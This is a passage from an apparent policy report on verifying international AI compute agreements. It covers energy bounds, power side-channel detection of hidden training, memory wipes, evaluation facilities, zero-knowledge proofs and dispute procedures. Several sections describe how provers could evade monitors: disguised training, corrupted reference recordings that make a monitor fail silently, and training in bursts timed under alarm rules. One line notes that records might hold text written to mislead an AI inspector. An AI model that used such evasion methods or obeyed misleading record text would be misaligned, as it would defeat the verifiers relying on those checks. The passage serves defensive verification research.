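3. In the worst case, the declared work really cost 1.10 picojoules per operation and the overhead was at its lowest. Undeclared work could use the difference without making the total suspicious.
4. The cheapest undeclared operations, in 8-bit integers, add only 0.51 picojoules each. Every declared operation therefore leaves enough energy for (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 = 2.14 undeclared ones.
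5. The overhead can vary by 41.2 watts. At 0.51 picojoules each, that pays for 81 trillion operations a second, or 0.26 of the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion.
6. Let h be the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work occupies. As a share of the same capacity, the energy limit on undeclared work is 2.14h + 0.26.
7. The undeclared work also has to fit into the remaining time, 1 − h. The A100 performs 8-bit integer operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the capacity limit is 2(1 − h).

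More declared work can hide more undeclared work but leaves less time to run it. The two limits are equal when 2.14h + 0.26 = 2(1 − h), which gives h = 0.42 and a value of 1.16 for both limits.

A value above one means that the verifier cannot rule out the chip having performed more undeclared operations than it could have completed in the declared format over the whole period. Only 58 per cent of the period is left for these operations, but the chip runs them at double speed. If the undeclared work also has to use a 16-bit format, the bound falls to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider that restriction reasonable for secret frontier training because they do not think training a frontier model from scratch with 8-bit integers is viable.

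The bound may be too pessimistic, since perhaps no real program can combine low-energy declared work, low overhead and low-energy undeclared work. To find out how much undeclared work a prover could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs with matching energy, one honest and one containing undeclared work. The largest amount that passed the energy test was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, while the formula allows 0.72 at that level of declared work. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

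A verifier with more information can do better. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Undeclared work it cannot exclude, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work used the declared number format. | 1.16 |
| The verifier has re-executed the declared work, measured its energy use, and knows the chip's clock speed and where its data were stored. | 0.34 |
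| Undeclared work costs at least as much per operation as a layer of a real language model. | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and had its data loaded throughout. | 0.059 |

These conditions are hard to meet. No deployable method lets an outsider read the clock speed reliably, and without that reading, re-execution leaves the bound at about 1. The third condition is an assumption about what the prover would want to hide, which the verifier cannot check.

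Even 0.059 of capacity is a large amount of computing in a country with many chips. If the figure held for a million H100s, the undeclared work could equal the full-speed output of 59,000 of them, enough for 10²⁶ operations in about twenty days. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues have no formula for a whole facility. But a limit set as a share of capacity allows more undeclared work as the number of chips grows.

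### Telling training from inference

The bound uses only total energy and ignores when the chip used it. Timing helps distinguish training from inference because training repeatedly updates the weights, which inference never does. Each update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded these patterns with a coil clamped around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI, and fitted a classifier to labelled examples. On models it had not been fitted to, the classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy.

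Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. To imitate a verifier facing an unfamiliar trick, they tested each disguise on a classifier fitted to the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the dip during the weight update raised this to at least 98 per cent. Because they added the rule to deal with that disguise, the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well the method would detect new ones.

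*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Its classifier identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari alternately improved the ways of disguising training and the classifier, ending with twenty families of disguise. Against the hardest ones, accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent.

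This method needs no new sensors, and Rahman and Tajdari tested it on machines with up to eight chips. But the prover's software reads out the telemetry and could falsify it, so the method depends on the same kind of tamper-resistant hardware as other records made by the chip. The method also misclassified about 3 per cent of non-training work as training. At that rate, a verifier that tested 100,000 honest chips once each would get about 3,000 false alarms.

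### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A classifier can miss a disguise that was not in the data used to fit it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a signature check instead. The verifier records the chip's supply current during the permitted work and later flags anything that differs from those recordings. The verifier needs no examples of training to build this detector, and a prover who wants to escape it has to make training closely resemble the declared work, which is harder than just making it look unlike training.

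By November 2026, Kimpson had recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200. The work used a language model with 168 million weights, and the declared part consisted of reading prompts, generating tokens and idling. The detection software divides the recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of the signal's shape, leaving out its overall strength. It then scores each window on how unusual it is compared with the declared work. Kimpson set the threshold for this score so that about 5 per cent of the windows in a separate set of recordings lie above it.

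The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows containing hidden training, under all five kinds of disguise that Kimpson tried. It wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of windows in which the chip was generating tokens and 0.1 per cent of those in which it was idle.

Kimpson also ran the check as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were suspicious. During one test day, the chip alternated between declared inference and episodes of hidden training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored. An alarm was already on when 47 of them started, and the median detection delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

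An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike the declared work. Undeclared scientific computing set off the monitor almost continuously, and an honest prover's new product would do the same if nobody had recorded it. The verifier therefore needs a procedure for investigating alarms before it accuses anyone.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The signature check requires the verifier to trust the reference recordings, which it has to make on the prover's own chip. One set of recordings defines normal work, and the other sets the threshold. Kimpson damaged each set in turn and distinguished two kinds of failure. In a loud failure, the monitor keeps flagging declared work, which alerts the verifier to a problem. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and doesn't flag declared work either, so the verifier has no warning.

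| Fault in the reference | What happened | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Idling was missing from both parts. | The monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of declared idle time. | Loud |
| Idling was missing from the definition of normal work but present in the recordings for the threshold. | The threshold rose, and the monitor missed all 188 training episodes. | Silent |
| Training made up about 5 per cent of the recordings for the threshold. | Detection of the best-hidden training fell to zero. | Silent |
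| Training made up 7 per cent of the definition of normal work. | The check missed every window of another ordinary training run. | Silent |

An inspector could cause the second fault by accident, by leaving one idle recording out of the data used to fit the monitor. The idle windows in that recording then score as highly unusual, the threshold rises to accommodate them, and AI training scores below it. The monitor raises no alarm, and the verifier may conclude that no training is taking place.

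Kimpson's main remedy is for the verifier to witness the recordings, under conditions in which the prover cannot train. This is partly circular, because the verifier must be sure what the chip is doing during the recordings, and it wants the monitor because it cannot otherwise be sure. But it needs this assurance only for a few recording sessions, when inspectors can be present and might load software that both sides have examined. Kimpson compares the difficulty to template-based inspections of nuclear warheads, in which inspectors must first establish that the template is authentic.

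The verifier should also record its reference over several sessions. A check against a short reference from a single day flagged 29 per cent of token generation on other days, compared with 11 per cent in the rest of the run that the reference came from. A longer reference that covered several days stayed stable over the five days of recording, but nobody has tested one over months.

Finally, the verifier can deliberately run training on the chip and check that the monitor raises an alarm. This would have immediately exposed the fault in which idling raised the threshold, because the monitor then flagged only 0.17 per cent of openly run training. It would not have exposed the third fault, in which 5 per cent of the threshold recordings contained training, because the monitor still flagged more than 99.6 per cent of ordinary training while missing the best-hidden kind. The test training therefore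 has to resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training would. Even with an undamaged reference, the lowest score for hidden training was only slightly above the threshold, at 0.658 compared with 0.629.

### The rhythm of a whole data centre

A sensor on every chip would be expensive and intrusive, so a verifier might prefer one meter on the power supply to a rack or building. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results about once a second, so the whole facility's power draw rises and falls fairly regularly. Inference usually lacks this rhythm because the mix of customers' requests keeps changing.

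The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so a test for one fixed frequency fails. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) borrows a solution from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. Its program cuts five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each one. It then looks for the path through the frames that follows the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump in frequency. A persistent rhythm that drifts slowly scores higher than random fluctuations.

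In simulations, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and only one, irregular training, hid a large share of the training. Its strongest form hid 73 per cent of the five-minute windows. In an experiment with a small language model, one form of irregular training needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result, and another needed 267 per cent more. A prover that hides from the meter in this way must therefore find nearly twice the computing power or more without being noticed.

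In the simulation, 13 per cent of the runs with the strongest disguise went undetected for a full day of 288 windows, at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. If each window had been an independent chance of detection, the verifier would almost certainly have caught each run. But at some rhythms the disguise worked in almost every window, so watching for longer helped little.

The meter also has to be on the chips' side of any large battery. Some operators may install batteries to protect the electricity grid from the swings in power demand that training causes, and a big enough battery would smooth those swings out of readings taken on the grid side. The verifier could add a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself.

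| Study | What it measured | Result without disguise | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Telemetry from nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Current into one H200, compared with declared work | All training windows flagged in the development recordings | At least 99.9% of windows flagged |
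| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | At least 96% detected | 27% of windows flagged, 87% of runs caught within a day |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because each study used different disguises. For example, Kimpson's recordings did not include the disguise on which the two classifiers performed worst.

### Why the energy bound is weak and detection strong

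A current sensor can detect hidden training in three seconds, but a power reading cannot exclude a whole chip's worth of undeclared work. This is because the energy bound ignores timing and covers anything the prover might run, including useless work such as multiplication by zeros, while the detection studies use timing but cover only the kinds of work the researchers tried. In the constructed case that hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity, the test compared only total energy. A signature check might well have flagged the undeclared part, but Kimpson and colleagues did not try one on it.

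The detection results do not bound how much work a prover could hide. A prover might generate extra answers with the declared model and use them to produce training data for another site. This work would presumably look just like declared inference, and neither the energy bound nor the signature check protects much against it.

A verifier also cannot assume that the 99.9 per cent would hold in a real data centre, because Kimpson used one chip, one small model and disguises that did not adapt to the detector. A state could practise against a copy of the monitor until it found a disguise that worked. A cloud company also runs many models under changing loads, and the verifier would need a recording of every declared workload. The data-centre study covers a whole facility, but all of its power readings are simulated, and the inference part of the simulation has not been checked against real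 measurements.

False alarms could be a serious problem when monitoring many chips. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a sensor each would produce more than 11,000 alarms an hour. This estimate is very uncertain because the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. The monitor raised no alarm during that half hour, but so short a test is statistically compatible with a rate of up to six an hour. The verifier could require suspicious readings to last longer before they trigger an alarm, but it would then miss brief periods of undeclared work.

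### Leaving no room for undeclared work

Undeclared work takes up capacity even when it looks exactly like declared work. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest compute accounting, in which the verifier adds up the computing time of all declared work and compares the total with the capacity of the known chips. If the prover says its chips were busy nearly all the time, it can make the totals match only by disclosing everything they did.

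The check is weaker if the prover says that some chips were idle. Suppose the prover has 10,000 H100s and the declared work accounts for 80 per cent of their time. The remaining time is equivalent to 2,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks at 40 per cent of peak speed. To prevent this, the prover could switch off the spare chips, or the verifier could keep them occupied.

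In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested timed tasks as a way to detect undeclared work. The verifier sends the chip a fresh puzzle and measures how long the answer takes. A chip busy with other work will answer late. When they ran language models on an Nvidia T4 alongside a puzzle based on guessing, the answers took longer, and a larger model delayed them more than a smaller one.

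One late answer to such a puzzle proves little, because the time depends on luck. Even an idle chip takes more than three times the average in about 5 per cent of cases. A long calculation whose steps must run in order gives much steadier times. Large matrix multiplications are another option, and they use the same parts of the chip as training. But a task that takes up the whole chip leaves no capacity for customers, so it suits idle chips better than busy ones.

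Monfared and colleagues also propose a test of spare memory. The verifier fills part of the chip's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a result that depends on all of it. If the prover has moved the data elsewhere to make room, fetching it over a slower connection makes the answer late. The test can run alongside declared inference, and it is well suited to catching undeclared training because training a model normally takes several times as much memory as running it.

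They call their measurements heuristic indicators, not proof. Another chip of the same model might produce the response instead of the tested chip. They accept this risk, but a treaty verifier could not, and would have to isolate the chip or set a time limit too short for outside help.

### Memory wipes

A secret training run has to store its unfinished weights. If the prover has to erase all of a cluster's memory from time to time, and network taps prevent it from sending a copy out first, the run has to start again after every wipe. A thousand H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 2.4 × 10²³ operations in a week, so weekly wipes would keep a hidden run below 10²⁴ operations. Weekly wipes would limit a cluster of 100,000 H100s much less, because it would pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.

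The prover demonstrates the erasure by filling its memory with data that the verifier can check. The engineering company Amodo Design has tested a version of this, as samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*:

1. The verifier sends a short random seed.
2. The prover calculates a long series of values from the seed, each of which depends on earlier ones, and writes them over everything in memory.
3. The verifier asks for the values at randomly chosen locations.
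4. The prover has to reply within about a millisecond. That is long enough to read a stored value but too short to calculate it again.

The fourth step depends on replacing a missing value taking more hashes than the processor can calculate in a millisecond. The processor in the test could calculate about 40,900 in that time, so Amodo Design arranged the values to make each replacement take at least 65,536.

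This guarantee takes a lot of computing. In the first design, filling 130 gibibytes would have required about 9 trillion hashes and taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into small sections reduced the time sharply. The company estimates from tests on H200 hardware that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. A daily wipe would take up about 3 per cent of the tray's working time. Including 15 terabytes of disk storage could make each wipe take more than 24 hours, because the test disk slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed once its fast cache was full.

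The method comes from research on much smaller devices. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, compared several such procedures for removing malicious software from cheap internet-connected devices. They found the procedures feasible, but none was best in every setting. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), the source of Amodo Design's method, warns against substituting a "proof of space", which shows that somebody has set aside a certain amount of storage but can leave a large part of the memory without any guarantee of erasure.

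The prover also has to wipe everything at the same time, or it could move data from one disk to another just ahead of the wipe. That includes memory in network switches, which Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to erase. Every machine has to keep some memory intact for the operating system and drivers that carry out the wipe. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the company erased more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes. For larger systems, it hopes to leave less than one gibibyte unerased.

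*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a reliable wipe would have to erase more than 99.99 per cent of a rack's memory, because small amounts left unerased add up. If each of a thousand trays kept one gibibyte, together they could hold about a terabyte, enough to store the weights of a very large model until the wipe was over. The paper rates wiping as "maybe impractical" to secure within a year, but considers proofs of work or memory, such as timed tasks, probably practical.

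## Examining confidential records and settling disputes

Most of the methods described so far give the verifier something it can't interpret alone, such as a hash from a network tap or an alarm from a current sensor. To reach a finding, the two parties need a way to examine the prover's confidential records without exposing them. They also need to agree on what happens when a test fails.

### One challenge from start to finish

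Suppose the verifier picks a hash that a network tap produced three weeks ago. In Cankaya's design, the evaluation facility is a few racks of computers inside the prover's data centre, with no connection to any other network except a few controlled optical links. The challenge then goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the hash into the facility over a link that carries light in one direction only. The prover monitors the link for any signal coming back.
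2. The prover brings in the matching stretch of network traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation, such as the software versions and batch size.
3. The facility's computers hash the traffic. If the result differs from the verifier's hash, the prover has failed the challenge.
4. The computers reassemble the packets into prompts, answers and files, and compare these with the manifest, a log in which the prover has noted what each stretch of traffic contains.
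5. They repeat the declared computation and compare the results.
6. They check the work against the agreed rules, for instance whether the model is on an approved list.
7. They compare their verdicts. If the verdicts agree, the answer leaves the facility and reaches both parties.

The prover can also publish a short version of the manifest with labels such as "answer to a customer" or "file download". This helps the verifier choose its challenges. The verifier doesn't have to trust the labels because the facility checks them.

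If the record passes, the answer contains only the hashes that the verifier challenged. If it fails, the answer can also point to the hashes of the suspicious data. Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle. A system called CIVET analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and shows the inspectors only a "go" or "no-go", because the measurements would reveal secrets about the weapon's design.

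The sixth step is easy when the rule is exact, as when the verifier compares a model with an approved list. Deciding whether an answer helped someone commit fraud takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using an AI inspector for such questions and cites a protocol that limits the inspector to four replies: true, false, unsure and error. The record might contain text written to mislead the inspector, and nobody has established how well inspectors would resist this. However, the prover has to keep its records, so the verifier can test them again with better software and may catch violations that earlier inspectors missed.

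### A neutral cluster or rival machines

Shavit proposes a cluster that the prover and verifier both trust. It has no outside connections or permanent storage, and either a third party runs it or the two oversee it together. It releases only "passed" or "failed", and a failure leads to an investigation. He suggests building one cluster for each type of AI chip, so differences between chips do not distort the comparison.

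This arrangement is vulnerable because everything depends on the same machines. A prover that knows of a hidden flaw in them may be able to turn a failure into a pass, while a verifier that knows of one may be able to extract the prover's secrets. A regulator and a company could probably agree on a trustworthy operator, but two rival states might not.

Cankaya's facility therefore has at least three sets of computers from different makers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data, and the facility releases an answer only if they all agree. For a false record to pass, the verifier's computers would have to make the same mistake as the others. This could happen if the sets shared a software library or a type of chip, so they should have as little in common as possible.

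Each party also needs fast AI chips to repeat the computation, but these chips are too complex for the party to check fully. Each set therefore includes a small, simple computer that stores the prover's claimed result. This computer sends the AI chip only the inputs, so that a corrupted chip cannot copy the claimed result, and then compares the chip's result with the claim.

Requiring agreement lets any one party block an answer. If a record is about to fail, the prover's computers can return a different result from the rest, and no verdict will leave the facility. The verifier then has evidence that something went wrong, but not that a violation occurred. Cankaya treats such a disagreement as sufficient grounds for an investigation.

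### What can still leak to the verifier

A few kilobits of smuggled data may be tolerable at the prover's main servers, but the evaluation facility needs stricter protection because the verifier's own computers handle weights, training data and customers' messages there. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. However, the facility is small enough to guard closely.

The verifier's computers could leak information by deliberately giving a wrong verdict, which stops the answer from leaving. The verifier can then learn something from the missing answer. Cankaya counts one bit for each such fault, but the choice of which test to spoil can carry more. With 3,200 tests a day, spoiling one a day can convey almost 12 bits, and spoiling up to three can convey about 32, enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key in four days.

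The parties can limit this leak by agreeing on a maximum number of faults, beyond which the verifier comes under suspicion. They could also release a single answer for each day's tests. That would reduce the leak to about one bit a day, but the verifier would not learn which record had failed without further steps.

The test itself can also leak confidential information. A verifier could write a program that fails a record whenever some secret number in it is odd, and so learn one bit per run. The computers should therefore run only programs that both parties have signed. This rule conflicts with keeping tests secret from the prover, so a prover that accepts secret tests would have to limit how often the verifier runs them.

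### Proving the result without opening the record

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier's computers don't have to handle the record. The prover shows that it knows private data w, which would include the model's weights, such that C(x, w) = y, where C is an agreed calculation, x is the public input and y is the public output. The proof reveals nothing else about w.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such proofs work for neural networks. The prover commits to the weights and other data, and expresses the network's calculations as equations in whole numbers. Many of these equations are very long sums. To check a sum of 2ⁿ terms, the prover and verifier go through n short rounds. In each round, the verifier picks a random number and the prover's reply halves the remaining problem. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and the verifier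 would almost certainly catch a prover that started with a false total. For functions that are hard to write as sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair it used appears in a table of correct pairs.

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one takes far longer than the original computation, although that time has fallen sharply. *Sable* (2026) presents a new proof system and compares it with two others, zkLLM and FlashProve. The table estimates how long each system would take to prove the record used earlier for exact replay, with 6,000 tokens and 100 billion active weights. An H100 can repeat that computation in about three seconds.

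| System | Hides the weights | Cost per weight and token (trillionths of a second) | Time to prove one record on one chip | Chips needed to prove 3,200 records a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Yes | 30.2 | 5 hours | 671 |
| *Sable* | Not yet | 0.48–0.75 | 5–7.5 minutes | 11–17 |
| FlashProve | Yes | 0.56 | 5.6 minutes | 12–13 |

The last two columns are extrapolations, and the systems ran on different chips. FlashProve's figure comes from 1,024-token texts, and longer texts require more computation per token. Published timings can also be hard to reproduce. When Xia and colleagues ran a public version of zkLLM on a 7-billion-weight model, their timings implied about 25 minutes for a 2,048-token text. The developers had reported about 13 minutes for a larger model on a similar chip.

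Still, proofs now take little enough computation to check samples of answers, though not every answer. Cankaya reaches this conclusion even with the older, higher computing requirements of zkLLM. In his example, 200,000 chips produce 17 billion answers a day with a model of 13 billion weights, and another 100 chips can prove about 11,000 of them. If every proof succeeds, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the answers broke the rules, though that could still be nearly five million answers a day.

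A prover can also save computing by proving only part of each calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that proves randomly chosen layers of a network, and reports a single run on a model with 70 billion weights. If a prover falsified one layer out of 80 and the verifier sampled eight, the chance of detection would be 10 per cent.

Proofs of training are less advanced. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of fine-tuning that changes only a small added part of the model. The proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The narrower proof by Liang and colleagues covers only the finished model's performance. On a text of 512 tokens, it took 16 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

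### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof establishes only the exact statement in its equations. Xia and colleagues give the example of a provider that keeps a model's declared size and structure but chooses weights that make it behave like a much smaller model. The proof is still valid, although the customer may have paid for a large model. In the version of zkLLM they tested, the equations did not even tie the values of the weights to the claim, so a proof passed after they altered the weights.

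A proof also doesn't show which chip did the work, when, or what else the chip was doing. To be useful in monitoring, it has to refer to a hash that a tap or chip recorded at the time, and the verifier still needs its other methods to look for undeclared work. To show that the declared work was allowed, the prover would need a further proof, for example that the model was on the approved list, and a rule that depends on judgement is difficult to write as an equation.

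Rounding is a problem here too, because the equations use whole numbers while AI chips usually calculate with rounded fractions. The result may therefore differ slightly from the one on record. Cankaya considers it an open problem to reproduce a chip's exact rounding inside a zero-knowledge proof. *Sable* specifies every rounding step in the function it proves, but it doesn't yet keep the weights secret.

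| Method | What must fail for a false pass | What must fail for a leak | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral cluster | The shared machines or their operator | The cluster's isolation, or its operator | Rival states may not trust the same machines. |
| Machines from different makers | The verifier's own machines, in the same way as the others | The prover's checks on outputs, timing and faults | The design is still a draft. |
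| Zero-knowledge proof | The equations, the cryptography or their link to the recorded hash | The proof system's secrecy | Proofs are expensive, and most systems require the model's structure to be public. |

All three methods also depend on the test, because if it accepts a false training transcript, the result will be a pass however good the facility is.

### When the results do not match

Sometimes the hash is correct, but repeating the computation gives an answer that differs from the recorded one by, say, a single word. A chip may have malfunctioned, an engineer may have logged a batch size of 63 instead of 64, or the prover may have changed the word to smuggle out information. The facility finds the same mismatch in each case, so it cannot identify the cause from the mismatch alone.

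This ambiguity weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, a prover that stood to gain 60 or lose 100 complied if its chance of detection was above 37.5 per cent. Suppose the tests detect 90 per cent of violations, but the verifier can show that the cause was deliberate in only 40 per cent of those cases. The prover then faces a 36 per cent chance of punishment, so it again expects to gain by cheating. More sampling could raise that chance to 40 per cent at most, whereas better attribution could raise it to 90 per cent.

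Treating every mismatch as cheating would be no better. Cankaya expects that false accusations would soon destroy an agreement. He cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs. He wants the parties to test the system before they rely on it, so they know which faults are common and what causes them.

If the verifier knew the rate of honest faults, it could learn from repeated mismatches even if it could not explain any single one. Suppose honest faults spoil one record in 10,000. With 3,200 challenges a day, the verifier should expect about 10 mismatches a month. If the prover also falsifies one record in 10,000, the number rises to about 19. An honest prover would reach 19 by chance in only about one month in 200, so the verifier would have good reason to investigate. But the prover might deliberately run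 unreliable equipment during the trial period to raise the agreed fault rate enough to hide later cheating.

Even when a violation is proven, it may be unclear who committed it. If a customer trains a forbidden model on rented chips, the cloud company and the host government may know nothing about it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies and host governments to report violations. Because they are closer to the chips, they should notice a problem before an international verifier does, and they would have to explain a failure to report it.

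### Twelve thousand alarms an hour

Sensors could produce many more ambiguous signs. Kimpson's current monitor raised one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idling. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce 100,000/8.35, or about 12,000, false alarms an hour. (The slightly lower estimate given earlier also counted half an hour in which the chip was busy.) If each alarm took one person an hour to deal with, about 12,000 people would have to be on duty day and night.

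This is an illustration, not a forecast. A single alarm is very weak evidence of the true rate. Kimpson's upper bound would mean about 60,000 alarms an hour, and the corresponding lower bound about 600. Conditions also varied between days, and the check flagged 9 per cent of idle windows on the day used to set its threshold but only 0.1 per cent the day before. The calculation also treats the chips as independent, but in a real data centre one software update might set off thousands of monitors together.

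A stricter rule would reduce alarms. Kimpson tried rules ranging from two suspicious windows out of three to five out of five, and all of them still caught every hidden training episode. The false alarm lasted no more than about 15 seconds, so a rule that required ten minutes of suspicious readings would have ignored it. But a prover that knew the rule could train in nine-minute bursts.

Pooling the results may be better, because a large training run uses many chips at once. The verifier could divide the 100,000 chips into groups of 1,000 and investigate only when ten chips in one group are in alarm at the same time. At the rate in the example, each group would average 0.5 chips in false alarm at any moment. If the alarms are independent, false alarms would trigger an investigation about once every three years across all the groups.

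A run on hundreds of chips in one group would stand out immediately. But if a prover used one chip in each group, it would take about two months on average for enough false alarms to coincide with the real one. By then, the hundred chips could have performed about 2 × 10²³ operations, assuming they were H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed. False alarms with a shared cause would also make the calculation unreliable, since an update that set off ten monitors in every group would trigger a hundred investigations.

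### From an anomaly to a finding

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't by itself show that a state has broken its agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure with increasing levels of disclosure that always ends by attributing the anomaly to technical error or malice. He leaves the procedure for others to design.

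Baker and colleagues list possible responses from least to most burdensome: requests for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive checks in a narrow area, temporary shutdowns of computing clusters, and partial penalties. Together with the challenge procedure, these responses suggest four steps.

| Step | What happens | What it can settle | What it costs the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
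| Repeat the test | The facility tests the same record again on spare machines. | Whether a temporary fault in the facility caused the mismatch | Very little |
| Disclose more | The prover explains the mismatch and brings neighbouring records, repair logs or intermediate results into the facility. | Whether somebody recorded the wrong details | More of its secrets enter the facility. |
| Inspect | Inspectors examine the chips, cables and seals, and the cluster may have to stop. | Whether hardware failed or someone tampered with it | Access to the site and lost computing time |
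| Reach a finding | An agreed body decides between error, fault and violation. | Who is responsible and what happens next | Possible penalties |

The steps need deadlines. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so a month-long inquiry could end long after the violator has benefited. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an executive council handles disputes within hours or days, in the hope that states will wait for its ruling before acting on their own. The procedure draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The council can ask the agreement's technical body to collect documents and hold closed meetings. If it finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, restrict the state's AI work or require the state to give up hardware.

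A verifier might also abuse the procedure by causing mismatches, if every mismatch entitles it to more disclosure. The third party's computers help expose this, because a fault that keeps appearing only on the verifier's machines is evidence against the verifier. The parties could also agree to send any additional records to the same facility and release only another short answer.

Some cases will remain unresolved. For example, a burnt-out chip may no longer show whether somebody damaged it deliberately. In such cases, the council could order closer monitoring for a fixed period without assigning blame. This would burden an honest prover, but less than a false conviction would, and it would stop a dishonest prover from repeatedly using the same excuse without consequence.

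### Missing records, refusal and withdrawal

Cankaya treats a missing record as a failed challenge. If a missing record counted only as inconclusive, the prover could delete every record that would incriminate it.

But storage sometimes fails. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1 per cent chance of being lost before the verifier asks for it. With 3,200 challenges a day, a prover that kept one copy of each record would fail about 11,700 challenges a year through bad luck. If it kept three copies in different places and the losses were independent, it would fail about one a year. In the earlier estimate by Cankaya and colleagues, storing the outgoing traffic came to less than 1 per cent of a data centre's cost, so three copies would come to less than 3 per cent. A strict rule on missing records is therefore fair if the agreement also requires enough copies.

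It is harder to decide how to treat a prover that refuses a test. Shavit counts refusal as a sign of guilt. Otherwise, a guilty prover would refuse whenever a test was likely to expose it, and the probability of detection would be meaningless. The prover also agreed to the tests when it joined, so it has little basis for objecting that they are unexpected.

An honest prover may have reasons to refuse a request to examine its records. The records might contain military secrets or foreign customers' private data, or the prover might have found a security flaw in the evaluation facility. A hostile verifier could also make a demand that no state would accept, then present the refusal as an admission of guilt.

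A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when honest provers rarely refuse. Suppose that 5 per cent of the provers facing a demand are cheating, and that nine out of ten cheats refuse. If one honest prover in ten also refuses, 32 per cent of those who refuse are cheating. If only one honest prover in a hundred refuses, 83 per cent are. A facility that reliably protects secrets therefore makes refusal stronger evidence, because it removes honest provers' best reason to refuse.

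I think the verifier should count it as a failure if the prover refuses a routine challenge that the agreement describes in detail. If the prover refuses an unusual demand, such as access to a military site, the verifier should first offer another way to answer the same question, perhaps through inspectors from a third country. If the prover rejects every alternative, its claim to innocence is much weaker.

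The prover can also leave the agreement, as North Korea's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency showed. In 1992, inspectors found that the country's plutonium did not match its declaration. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, and in 1993 North Korea refused and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board found that the country had breached its obligations and referred the case to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, but announced it again in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The discrepancy had made the inspectors suspicious and the refusal had made them more so, but neither gave them access to the two sites.

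That treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. For AI, this could be too long or too short, depending on what the prover is allowed to do in the meantime. In three months, 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ operations. An agreement could keep all limits and monitoring in force during the notice period, and require the prover to answer outstanding challenges before it leaves. A state determined to leave might ignore these rules too, but it would be breaking them openly, and the other parties would know they had to respond.
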